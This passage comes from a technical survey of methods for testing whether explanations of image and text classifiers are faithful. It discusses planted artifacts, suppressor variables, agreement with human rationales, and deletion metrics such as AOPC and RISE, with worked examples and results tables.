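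The relevant subset R has to include places where an alteration could have appeared, even if none did. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model can recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top, so an explainer that highlights that space is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore define R as every part of the image that any of the alterations could have changed.

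They require that an explainer put nearly all its weight inside R, and that the weight on features with no information about the label shrink towards zero as the model becomes more accurate. For explainers that give every pixel a number, they measure the share of the total absolute weight that falls inside R. For methods that only pick words, they use precision and recall.

### How the explainers did

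For the image tests, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. They used five alterations: blurring the edges, darkening the center, shifting the colors in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and adding a watermark. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 and kept the 70% with test accuracy above 95%. The explainers were LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, and GradCAM. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and GradCAM uses the responses of the network's last convolutional layer.

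None of the methods consistently put close to 100% of the weight inside R. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% inside regions that covered 40% of the image. Random weights would put 40% there, so SHAP did clearly better than chance, but nearly a third of its weight was on parts of the photograph that could not have helped the network.

The explainers were often better at detecting a watermark that was present than one that was absent. LIME, for instance, can easily hide a watermark but cannot easily add one. An explanation of a negative prediction may therefore highlight the bird when the reason is the missing watermark.

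Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alterations were. SHAP gave watermarks more weight as the font grew, but the other combinations of explainer and alteration showed no consistent trend. SHAP's trend is the opposite of what someone looking for artifacts needs, because people can usually see the obvious ones without an explainer.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised r, so that the birds became partly informative again. This case has no single correct answer, but they derive a minimum share for the altered region by dividing the model's accuracy between that region and the rest of the image with Shapley values, the game-theoretic method behind SHAP. For a nearly perfect model, the minimum is 1.5 − r, or 80% when r = 0.7. Many explanations gave the region less than this, and even with SHAP, the region's share clearly fell as r rose only when the alteration was a watermark.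 This is weaker evidence against SHAP than the result at r = 0.5, because SHAP divides up the model's output for one image, not its accuracy over many.

The text experiments used beer reviews with random labels. Zhou and colleagues changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative, and the networks reached over 97% accuracy. The researchers first tested attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the review. Some researchers treat these weights as explanations. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. However, the network combines each word with its context before it applies attention, so some of the weight on a neighboring word may reflect the article next to it.

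Two versions of the network that selects words before it predicts did far better. Both picked out the articles almost perfectly, except that one tended to choose the first few words of every review at the lowest selection rate. In a harder test, the articles in one half of the review matched the label and those in the other half did not. Both versions still selected mostly articles but included some from the uninformative half. A reader would wrongly conclude that those articles had influenced the prediction.

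### Pasted objects, bird parts and shapes

An earlier benchmark, BAM, does not require knowing exactly how important a feature is. To build it, Yang and Kim (2019, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into pictures of scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so objects should matter more to the object network than to the scene network, and an explainer should reflect that difference.

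They also tested whether explainers would highlight something that had almost no effect. They adjusted the pixels of a dog picture until adding it to a scene barely changed the network's output. Most explainers gave the area much more weight with the dog than without it in over 80% of images. GradCAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions, and they also made the fewest such errors with the pasted objects.

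For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth generated images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Several smaller sets of parts may each be enough to identify a species. For example, it may be the only species with its beak and tail, and also the only one with its wings and feet. The researchers compare an explanation with the sufficient set it matches best and measure recall against that set, so an explainer is not penalised because the model used one sufficient set instead of another. Highlighting the whole bird would give perfect recall, so a separate score penalises explanations that include irrelevant parts.

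They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so that a tester can remove a beak without showing the network an unfamiliar kind of image. Their images look like cartoons, but they also tried versions with real backgrounds and textured parts. The networks learned to ignore the additions, and the measurements hardly changed.

The image tests in Lee and colleagues' XAI-Units show why the model must need the planted feature to make its prediction. They placed shapes on textured backgrounds and measured the share of the weight that fell on the shape. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, explainers of a convolutional network, a common type for images, put about 95% of the weight on the shape. When certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds, the share fell to about 50%. It fell because the network had learned to use the background, not because the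 explainers had become worse.

### Features that help the model but do not predict the label

In all these tests, the features that carry information about the label are supposed to be the ones the model uses. The two can come apart even in a model with two features. Let s be a signal that is either 1 or −1, and let d be a random disturbance with an average of zero, unrelated to s. A model receives two measurements and has to predict y:

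x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, y = s.

The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which removes the disturbance and gives exactly s. It needs x₂ to do this, even though x₂ by itself gives no information about y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

For an input with s = 1 and d = −3, x₁ = −2 and x₂ = −3, and the model correctly outputs 1. SHAP compares each feature with its average of zero and gives x₁ a weight of −2 and x₂ a weight of 3, so the suppressor looks like the reason for the prediction and the only informative feature looks like evidence against it. Deletion leads to the same conclusion for this input, since replacing x₂ with zero changes the output to −2, which is the wrong class, while replacing x₁ with zero raises it to 3. On average over many inputs, deleting x₁ increases the squared error by 1 + σ², where σ² is the variance of d, and deleting x₂ increases it by σ², so the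 two features look almost equally important when the disturbance is strong.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how popular explainers behave on a more general version of the example, in which x₂ is only correlated with the disturbance in x₁. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give weight to the suppressor, and so does pixel flipping when used as an explainer. The suppressor can get more than twice the weight of the informative feature, so checking only the top-ranked features does not avoid the problem. The methods that give the suppressor zero weight use statistics of the training data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, weights each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the simple example the output equals s, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for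 x₂.

The weight on x₂ is correct as a description of the model, which would do worse without x₂, but it is wrong if the reader takes it to mean that x₂ is linked to y. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that readers usually do take it that way. They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a high weight on age could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in older people, or that the model is unreliable. Similarly, a high weight on race or sex in a hiring model might mean that the model discriminates, or that it is removing the effect of that attribute from another feature.

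Haufe and colleagues therefore propose that an explainer should give weight to a feature only if it is statistically associated with the label. This rule is too strict when applied to one feature at a time, because it would also exclude both features of the XOR task, which together fully determine the label. The rule wouldn't suit every user either, and Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including age.

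### Suppressors in images

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested whether suppressors cause problems in larger networks. They hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, like Tetris pieces, in noisy 64-by-64-pixel images. In one task, the label depended on which shape was present at a fixed position. In others, the shape moved and rotated, or the label depended on a combination of the two shapes. The relevant pixels were those in the shapes. When the positions were fixed, they also included the pixels where the other shape would have been.

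To create suppressors, Clark and colleagues smoothed the noise so that neighboring pixels were correlated. A pixel just outside the shape then carries information about the noise inside it, which a network can use to distinguish the shape from the noise. They compared 16 explainers on these images and on images with unsmoothed noise. Smoothing lowered the explainers' scores in most cases. When the shape's position varied between images, a simple edge-detection filter beat nearly all the explainers on the smoothed images, though it uses no information about the network. PatternNet, an explainer designed partly to handle suppressors, worked well on the linear task but less well on most of the others.

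The comparison with the edge filter is less damaging than it sounds, because Clark and colleagues say that the moving shapes had to stand out strongly for the networks to learn the task, which also makes them easy for an edge filter to find. The drop caused by smoothing is also ambiguous. If the networks did use background pixels to cancel noise, an explainer that highlighted those pixels was faithful but scored lower for it. The scores measure how well an explainer finds pixels linked to the label, as Clark and colleagues intended.

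### Objections to planted data

A model can still find a shortcut that the designers did not plan. Zhou and colleagues retrained a network on an earlier set of images in which dogs and birds always appeared on particular backgrounds. The designers of that set had treated the background as the relevant part, but Zhou and colleagues found that a network could reach high accuracy using the animal alone, the background alone, or both. They raise a similar objection to BAM. Yang and Kim had checked that the pasted objects mattered by cutting them out and measuring accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a network may fail on such images simply because they look strange. The cut-out also leaves the object's outline, which can reveal what it was.

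Randomising the labels closes these routes, but it does not fully determine the model's behaviour. A network with 95% accuracy may have been influenced by the bird in the other 5% of images, though Zhou and colleagues consider this effect too small to explain the scores they found. The network could also have memorised some of the random training labels from the birds. That would not raise its accuracy on new images, but it could make the output respond slightly to plumage, and an explainer that gave plumage a little weight would then be right. Memorisation seems unlikely to account for all of the 31% that SHAP put outside R.

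The other common objection is that planted signals are unlike real ones. A watermark sits in one place and reveals the answer, while the signs of a disease may be faint and spread over the whole image, so an explainer that passes could still fail in practice. Yang and Kim accept this but reply that an explainer that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones. This is plausible, though not always true. Integrated gradients did badly on Lee and colleagues' hand-built network with cancelling features and much better on a trained one. Lee and colleagues instead defend artificial models as the only way to guarantee that a model behaves as expected. Haufe and colleagues regard planted data as a partial check that is most useful for finding counterexamples.

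Zhou and colleagues suggest that, before explaining a real model, a developer plant a known artifact in the same kind of data, train a model that has to use it, and check whether the chosen explainer finds it. This brings the test closer to the real application, although the developer still has to guess what kind of artifact to plant.

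## Tests against features that people marked as relevant

Planting a feature requires building a dataset and training a model on it. To check an explainer on real data, a tester can instead use features that people have marked as relevant. These marks may already exist, often made for another purpose, such as a box around the object in a photograph or underlining beneath the sentences that justify a label. Sometimes the relevant features are clear from common sense and don't need marking. For example, anyone who knows English grammar can find the noun that makes a verb singular or plural.

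### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to compare heatmaps of crowded photographs. The explainer receives the name of an object in the picture, such as "dog", and produces a heatmap for that class. It scores a hit if the highest-weight pixel lies on any of the dogs, and a miss otherwise. They calculate accuracy, hits / (hits + misses), for each class and then average over the classes.

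They used 4,952 images from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection, where people had drawn boxes around the objects, and 40,137 from COCO, where people had traced outlines. They extended each marked region by 15 pixels, because some heatmaps were very coarse. They also report scores for a difficult subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class of object is present. These are some of the accuracies (%) for one network, GoogLeNet:

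| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs. Excitation backprop, Zhang and colleagues' own method, does something similar but uses only connections with positive weights. Its contrastive version subtracts the map for "not a dog" from the map for "dog".

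Always choosing the center of the image scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, because many photographs show one large object in the middle. LRP's 72.8% is only 3.3 points higher, and on one of the other networks LRP scored 68.1%, slightly worse than choosing the center.

Which method scores best also depends on how the tester uses the marks. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues turned each heatmap into a box and counted an error if the box's intersection over union with the true box was too low. The contrastive method had a higher error than the gradient, 57.0% versus 41.6%, because it tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. The version without the subtraction had the lowest error, 38.7%.

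One of their examples of failure is a heatmap for "sink" that highlights the faucet. They explain that sinks and faucets often appear together, so the network's attention wrongly falls on the faucet. But if the network learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the heatmap is an accurate explanation, even though the pointing game counts it as a miss.

### Marked passages in ERASER

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. The marked passages are called rationales. The benchmark has two scores for explainers that select passages. Token F1 combines precision P and recall R over individual words as 2PR / (P + R). IOU F1 is computed over whole passages and counts a selected passage as correct if its intersection over union with a marked one is above 0.5. If a person marked ten words and the explainer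 selected eight of them plus the next two, the intersection over union is 8/12, or about 0.67, so the selected passage counts as correct.

For explainers that give every word a weight, DeYoung and colleagues vary K from the top of the ranking to the bottom, plot precision against recall, and measure the area under the curve (AUPRC). This removes the need to choose K. The table gives the AUPRC for three explainers and for random weights. It also gives the agreement between annotators as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

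| Task | κ | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of a treatment, from trial reports | not measured | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages | 0.618 | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 0.712 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| Claims that a text supports or refutes | 0.854 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
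| Questions that need several sentences | 0.728 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.619 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.743 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Attention weights agreed best with people on five of the seven tasks. LIME did no better than random on three of them, although it had the best results on most of ERASER's deletion scores. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention may therefore give plausible explanations that are not faithful. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) reports a similar trade-off, in which explanations that pair up interacting phrases agreed better with people than weights on single words did, but scored lower on comprehensiveness. The weights on single words often agreed with people less than random weights did.

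The marks are an imperfect standard even for plausibility. In film reviews, about 30% of the words an individual annotator marked fell outside the agreed rationale. Many of the original annotators also marked only enough evidence to justify the label, so an explainer that highlights a different, equally good sentence scores lower on precision. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected more exhaustive marks for some of the test data.

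ERASER also includes the network by Lei and colleagues that selects words before it predicts. DeYoung and colleagues regard its selections as faithful by construction because the predictor receives nothing else, though the handshakes described earlier are a reason for some caution. Without training on human marks, this network reached an F1 of 0.920 at classifying film reviews, but its selections had a token F1 of only 0.322 and an IOU F1 of 0.012. The IOU F1 is probably so low partly because the network can pick scattered words, while the annotators marked phrases. Even so, the network classified the reviews very well using mostly words that people had not marked.

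### Stitched documents and verbs

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, wanted tests that don't need people to mark features. Besides the cost of marking, they objected that an explanation should reflect what the model attends to, even if people would attend to something else. In their example, from a collection of posts to 20 newsgroups, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a classifier probably learns to associate the name with electronics. LRP gave the name a high weight, but the person who marked the relevant words did not include it.

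Their first test shuffles the sentences of many documents and joins them, ten sentences at a time, into hybrid documents. A network classifies each hybrid, and the explainer's top word counts as a hit if it comes from a document whose true label is the predicted class. If the network assigns a hybrid newsgroup post to Middle East politics, the top word should come from a post to that group. They discarded hybrids with no sentence from the predicted class, which were 14–20% of the newsgroup hybrids and almost none of the Yelp hybrids.

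The other test uses English sentences cut off just before a verb. A network reads the words so far and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. When the prediction is right, the word the explainer ranks highest should be the subject. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", the subject is "link".

Poerner and colleagues trained up to five kinds of network for each test. The table gives the range of pointing-game accuracies across the networks and a comparison on 188 newsgroup posts for which a person had listed the relevant words.

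| Explainer | Stitched Yelp reviews | Stitched newsgroup posts | Human word lists | Subject of the verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.62–0.67 |
| LRP | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.72–0.85 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.61–0.70 | 0.25–0.79 | 0.07–0.74 | 0.19–0.63 |
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.27 |
| Last word before the verb | | | | 0.66–0.67 |

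LIMSSE, their variant of LIME, runs the model on short extracts of one to six words instead of on copies with random words removed. It did best on stitched documents but was no better at finding the subject than a rule that always picks the last word, because an extract of at most six words cannot show that a verb depends on a distant noun. The Yelp scores look high mainly because there are only two classes. The network usually predicts the class that most of the words come from, so a randomly picked word is right about two thirds of the time.

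Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that both tests have exceptions. A positive review can contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history [are]" the word "few" is a reasonable clue to the plural although it is not a noun. They argue that these exceptions make the absolute scores unreliable but that explainers can still be compared. The comparison is fair only if the exceptions affect all explainers equally. If a network does use "few", an explainer that detects this scores lower on that example than one that simply favors nouns.

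### A horse classifier that used a copyright tag

All these tests assume that an accurate model uses the features that people would use. On its website about explanation tests, DFKI, a German AI research center, calls this the central assumption and mentions the common precaution of scoring only correct, confident predictions.

The precaution does not help if a model is right for the wrong reason. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. The latter is an older design that summarises an image by statistics about many small patches and passes the summary to a linear model. The two were almost equally good at classifying horses, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

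LRP heatmaps showed that the network relied on the horse. The Fisher vector classifier relied almost entirely on the bottom left corner of the image, which contained a copyright tag. The average heatmap over many horse images showed the same pattern. When Bach and colleagues removed the tag from an image, the Fisher vector heatmap changed completely, but the network's hardly changed. In a less extreme case, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the water below the boat in boat images.

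In the pointing game, a heatmap that peaks on the copyright tag is a miss. A heatmap that peaks on the horse would be a hit, although it would misdescribe the Fisher vector classifier. The box is the same for both classifiers because the person who drew it knew nothing about either of them. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that all such tests use a standard of relevance that is independent of the model. The example depends on LRP being right about the tag. Bach and colleagues had checked this by adding noise to image regions, and the classifier's score fell faster when they started with LRP's highest-weight regions than when they chose regions at random.

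Bach and colleagues then used the boxes to judge the classifiers. They divided the average weight per pixel outside the box by the average inside it, and took a high ratio to mean that a classifier relied on the surroundings. The Fisher vector classifier had particularly high ratios for boats and aeroplanes, and the network's were generally lower. This test assumes that the explanations are accurate, whereas a pointing game assumes that the model behaves well and judges the explainer. In their university lecture *Evaluating XAI*, Covert and Lee (2022) note that tests against human marks also penalise a model for using legitimate signals that people have not yet discovered.

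### The argument that these tests measure plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, including labels that people provide. An explainer should work as well for wrong predictions as for right ones, but human labels reflect what the model ought to do, so a test that uses them measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg list Poerner and colleagues' paper among those that confuse plausibility with faithfulness. This seems a little harsh, since Poerner and colleagues reject human marking for the same reason and also tested explainers on wrong predictions of the verb. But their stitched documents do depend on human labels, and both of their tests assume that the network has learned the task in the expected way.

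Agreement with people can also mislead the tester. According to *AttributionLab* (2023), confirmation bias may lead a tester to accept a heatmap that highlights the expected object even though the network used something else.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation can help people without being faithful. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the explanation looked sensible, and so would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false.

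### When agreement with people still matters

The objection is weaker for tasks that leave little doubt about which features are relevant. Poerner and colleagues give the example "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope [verb]". The two nearest nouns are singular, so a network that reliably predicts a plural verb in sentences like this must be using "children". This is the same reasoning as with planted data, but it does not apply to every sentence in the test. In about two thirds of them the subject is the last word before the verb, and a network could succeed on those without having learned any grammar. A stricter test would use only sentences in which the subject is the only clue to whether the verb should be singular or plural.

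Agreement with the features people marked also matters when deciding whether to approve a model. A hospital does not want a classifier that recognises a disease by a tag on the image, however accurate it is. Bach and colleagues recommend using heatmaps during data collection and model selection to verify that a classifier relies on the right features. If it doesn't, a developer can pick another model or change the data. The explainer must first pass a test of faithfulness, because an unfaithful one may produce a reassuring heatmap for a bad classifier.

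In other uses, the explanation only needs to be plausible. Covert and Lee mention heatmaps that direct a doctor's attention to part of an image, where it is reasonable to score the classifier and the explainer together against what an expert would mark. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people cannot understand an implausible explanation and so cannot use it. Dembinsky and colleagues also consider plausibility a quality of a good explanation, because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret, but they list it separately from faithfulness. These views are consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg, who ask researchers to name the quality they are measuring and choose a test that suits it.

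### Recent use

Researchers also apply this comparison to language models. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) has models quote the parts of a text that justify their answers, then compares the quotations with human rationales. It presents this comparison as a measure of plausibility.

These tests are common in medical imaging because experts can mark where a disease is visible. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025), experts drew boxes on 50 images from each dataset. The paper reports intersection over union as well as the pointing game, because large boxes make the pointing game too easy.

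Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They compared GradCAM with radiologists on 520 findings in the Stanford images. GradCAM's peak fell inside the marked region for 57.5% of the findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a transformer, while the radiologists' points fell inside it for 88.8%.

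They also tested whether a prediction is more likely to be wrong when its heatmap looks wrong. They divided the chest's share of the weight by its share of the image, and calculated how often a correct positive finding scored higher on this measure than a false alarm, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For the convolutional network, the result was 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's confidence did better in all three places, with 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

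Combining the heatmap with the model's confidence could make warnings about errors less reliable. At the training hospital, for a given level of confidence, errors were slightly more likely when the heatmap was more concentrated on the chest. In Hanoi the opposite was true, so a combined warning system tuned at the training hospital did worse there than one that used no heatmaps. Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal came from the different mix of findings. In Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary case, plausible explanations helped users because they appeared only when the model was right. In these X-rays, the heatmaps for most false alarms looked as plausible as those for correct findings, probably because the evidence for a false alarm is usually in the chest too. A measure based on the exact site of the disease might better separate false alarms from correct findings, but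 it could not serve as a warning, because nobody knows the site in advance.

Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, adds to the pointing game a check of how much the classifier relies on the cancer. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumors do. GradCAM's peak fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of the others. Chance does not explain the gap, because a randomly placed peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts. About half of the gap came from differences between the cases. Mainly, cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the heatmaps located less well than solid lumps. Jaheen also filled in each cancer with the surrounding tissue and compared the drop in the classifier's score with the drop after filling in same-shaped areas elsewhere. The classifiers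 relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, so some of GradCAM's misses there may accurately show what the classifier used.

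## Deletion tests on an unchanged model

Jaheen filled in the cancers on mammograms to see how much the classifiers relied on them. A deletion test extends this check to an explainer's whole ranking. The tester removes features from highest weight to lowest, runs the model after each removal, and takes a fast fall in the output as a sign that the ranking is good. The model is not retrained, even though its training data may not have included inputs with parts missing.

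### The procedure

1. Run the model on the input and record its output for the class that the explanation is about, usually the predicted class.
2. Sort the features by explanation weight.
3. Overwrite the first feature, or the first small group, with a replacement value such as zero, the mean or random noise.
4. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the same class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 without restoring anything, until a chosen share of the input is gone.
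6. Plot the output against the amount removed, and reduce the curve to one number, usually an area.

The tester then averages the number over many inputs. If the tester removes the most relevant features first, a good ranking makes the output fall early, and if the least relevant go first, it keeps the output high for as long as possible. Testers usually also compare against a random order, because most models' output eventually falls whichever features the tester removes.

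### Pixel flipping

The first experiments with this procedure avoided the problem of choosing a replacement value. Bach and colleagues used handwritten digits because nearly all their pixels are black or white. They coded white as −1 and black as 1, so they could flip a pixel by multiplying it by −1. They used LRP to rank the pixels for a network that was 99.2% accurate, and averaged the network's output over the 983 fours and 1,011 threes in the test set.

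Flipping pixels can add evidence for another class as well as remove information. When Bach and colleagues flipped the highest-weight pixels of a 3, it turned into an 8, because some of those pixels were the blank ones on the left that an 8 would fill. The output for "3" therefore fell partly because the network now had evidence for another digit. They also tried to turn one digit into another deliberately, by computing the weights for a wrong class and flipping the pixels that counted most against it. The network came to identify some altered 3s as 8s, but its output for "9" rose only moderately when they altered 4s in the same way.

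They called the analysis semi-quantitative and reported curves without reducing them to a score. They expected photographs to be harder, since a gray box may hide a flower but not a gray road or a koala's fur.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* still uses the method under its original name, comparing GradCAM with LIME on 70 chest X-rays. The researchers set single pixels to zero for GradCAM and whole segments for LIME, so the two curves differ in what each step removes as well as in the explainer.

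### The area over the perturbation curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) adapted pixel flipping to color photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* and gave it a score. Let x⁽⁰⁾ be the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ the image after the tester has overwritten the k highest-ranked regions. With L steps, the area over the perturbation curve is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩,

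where f is the model's output for the predicted class and the angle brackets mean the average over all images. The term for k = 0 is always zero. AOPC is therefore the average fall in the output, and a larger value is better when the order is most relevant first.

Take a model that scores a film review by adding up the effects of four words:

output = 0.10 + 0.50 (excellent) + 0.25 (funny) + 0.10 (acting) + 0 (today).

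A review with all four words gets 0.95. The table shows the output as a tester deletes the words one at a time.

| Order of removal | 0 removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AOPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| excellent, funny, acting, today (best) | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| funny, excellent, acting, today | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Average of all orders | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.425 |
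| today, acting, funny, excellent (worst) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

For the best order, the falls are 0, 0.50, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.85, with an average of 0.59. The worst order still gets 0.26, because it also ends with every word deleted. An AOPC of 0.54 therefore means little unless the tester knows that random orders average 0.425 and the maximum is 0.59.

Swapping two neighboring words in the correct ranking lowers the score by the difference between their effects divided by L + 1. Swapping "excellent" and "funny" lowers it by 0.05, and swapping "acting" and "today" lowers it by 0.02, so mistakes about strong features matter more. The sizes of the weights don't affect the score. An explainer that gave the four words weights of 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would also score 0.59, although it would badly misdescribe the model.

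### The first large comparison

Samek and colleagues compared LRP heatmaps with sensitivity maps, which use the size of the gradient, and with deconvolution, which runs the network's layers backwards to trace the output to the pixels. They took 5,040 images from each of three collections. For the two scene collections, MIT Places and SUN397, they used the same network, trained on MIT Places. For ILSVRC2012, which contains photographs of objects, they used a network trained on such photographs.

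Each of the 100 steps overwrote a patch of 9×9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image, with random values, so the steps covered 15.7% in total. The process was repeated ten times to reduce the effect of the random values, which required about five million runs of the network for each heatmap method on each collection. Two such configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, with deconvolution second. On SUN397, sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. On MIT Places, with the same network, they did clearly better than random, at least in the first steps. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the SUN397 images being unlike the network's training images. A gradient depends on how the network behaves very close to the input, and training may not have shaped that behaviour well for unfamiliar images.

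They also point out that a gradient shows which change to a pixel would move the output fastest, whereas the test destroys a patch's content in an arbitrary way. The poor score therefore shows that the size of the gradient is a bad guide to which patches the network needs, though the gradients themselves may have been accurate.

All the methods were closer to the random order on the two scene collections than on the photographs of objects. Samek and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so removing any patch weakens the prediction somewhat. A small lead over random can therefore reflect the images more than the explainer.

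Several members of the team had developed LRP. They argue that the test didn't favor LRP, because it assumes only that a good heatmap ranks regions by relevance, and nothing about how LRP divides up the output. That is reasonable, but the comparison covered only three methods and did not include LIME or SHAP.

In a last experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that AOPC rose along with accuracy during training. They suggest that AOPC might help judge a network without labeled test images. But at least part of the rise could be because a better-trained network usually gives its predicted class a higher output. That output can then fall further, so AOPC can increase even if the heatmaps get no better.

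Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) added the reverse order in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the output fell fastest when they replaced the highest-ranked pixels first, more slowly in a random order, and slowest when they began with the lowest-ranked pixels. They used the area under the highest-first curve, where lower is better, to choose between two ways of passing LRP's weights through one type of layer. The new rule reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with one version of LRP and from 56.13 to 53.82 with another. Developers often use deletion tests to tune an explainer as well as to compare it with others.

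### RISE's deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the explainer *RISE*, which runs a classifier on thousands of copies of an image with random parts blacked out. A pixel's weight is the average output over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. They wanted to evaluate it without boxes drawn by people, and proposed two scores:

- deletion: start with the original image, set the highest-weight pixels to zero a group at a time, and take the area under the curve of the output. A lower score is better.
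- insertion: start with a blurred copy of the image, restore the original pixels in the same order, and take the area under the curve. A higher score is better.

If h₀, h₁, …, hₙ are the outputs after each step, and straight lines join the points, both areas are

(1/n) · Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ)/2.

For the best order in the four-word review, the deletion score is 0.319. Starting from an empty review and adding the words back in that order gives outputs of 0.10, 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95, so the insertion score is 0.731. The two scores add up to 1.05, which is the sum of the outputs for the full and empty reviews. If the model just adds up its features, this total is the same for every order, so the insertion score adds no new information. The two scores can rank explainers differently only if features interact or the tester uses different replacement values for the two tests.

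Petsiuk and colleagues used different baselines for deleting and restoring pixels. When they restored pixels to a plain background, the outline of the restored region could mislead the classifier, so an oval patch might look like a balloon. They therefore restored pixels to a blurred image, which avoids sharp outlines. Blurring doesn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

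They compared four explainers on two ImageNet classifiers:

| Explainer | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradCAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

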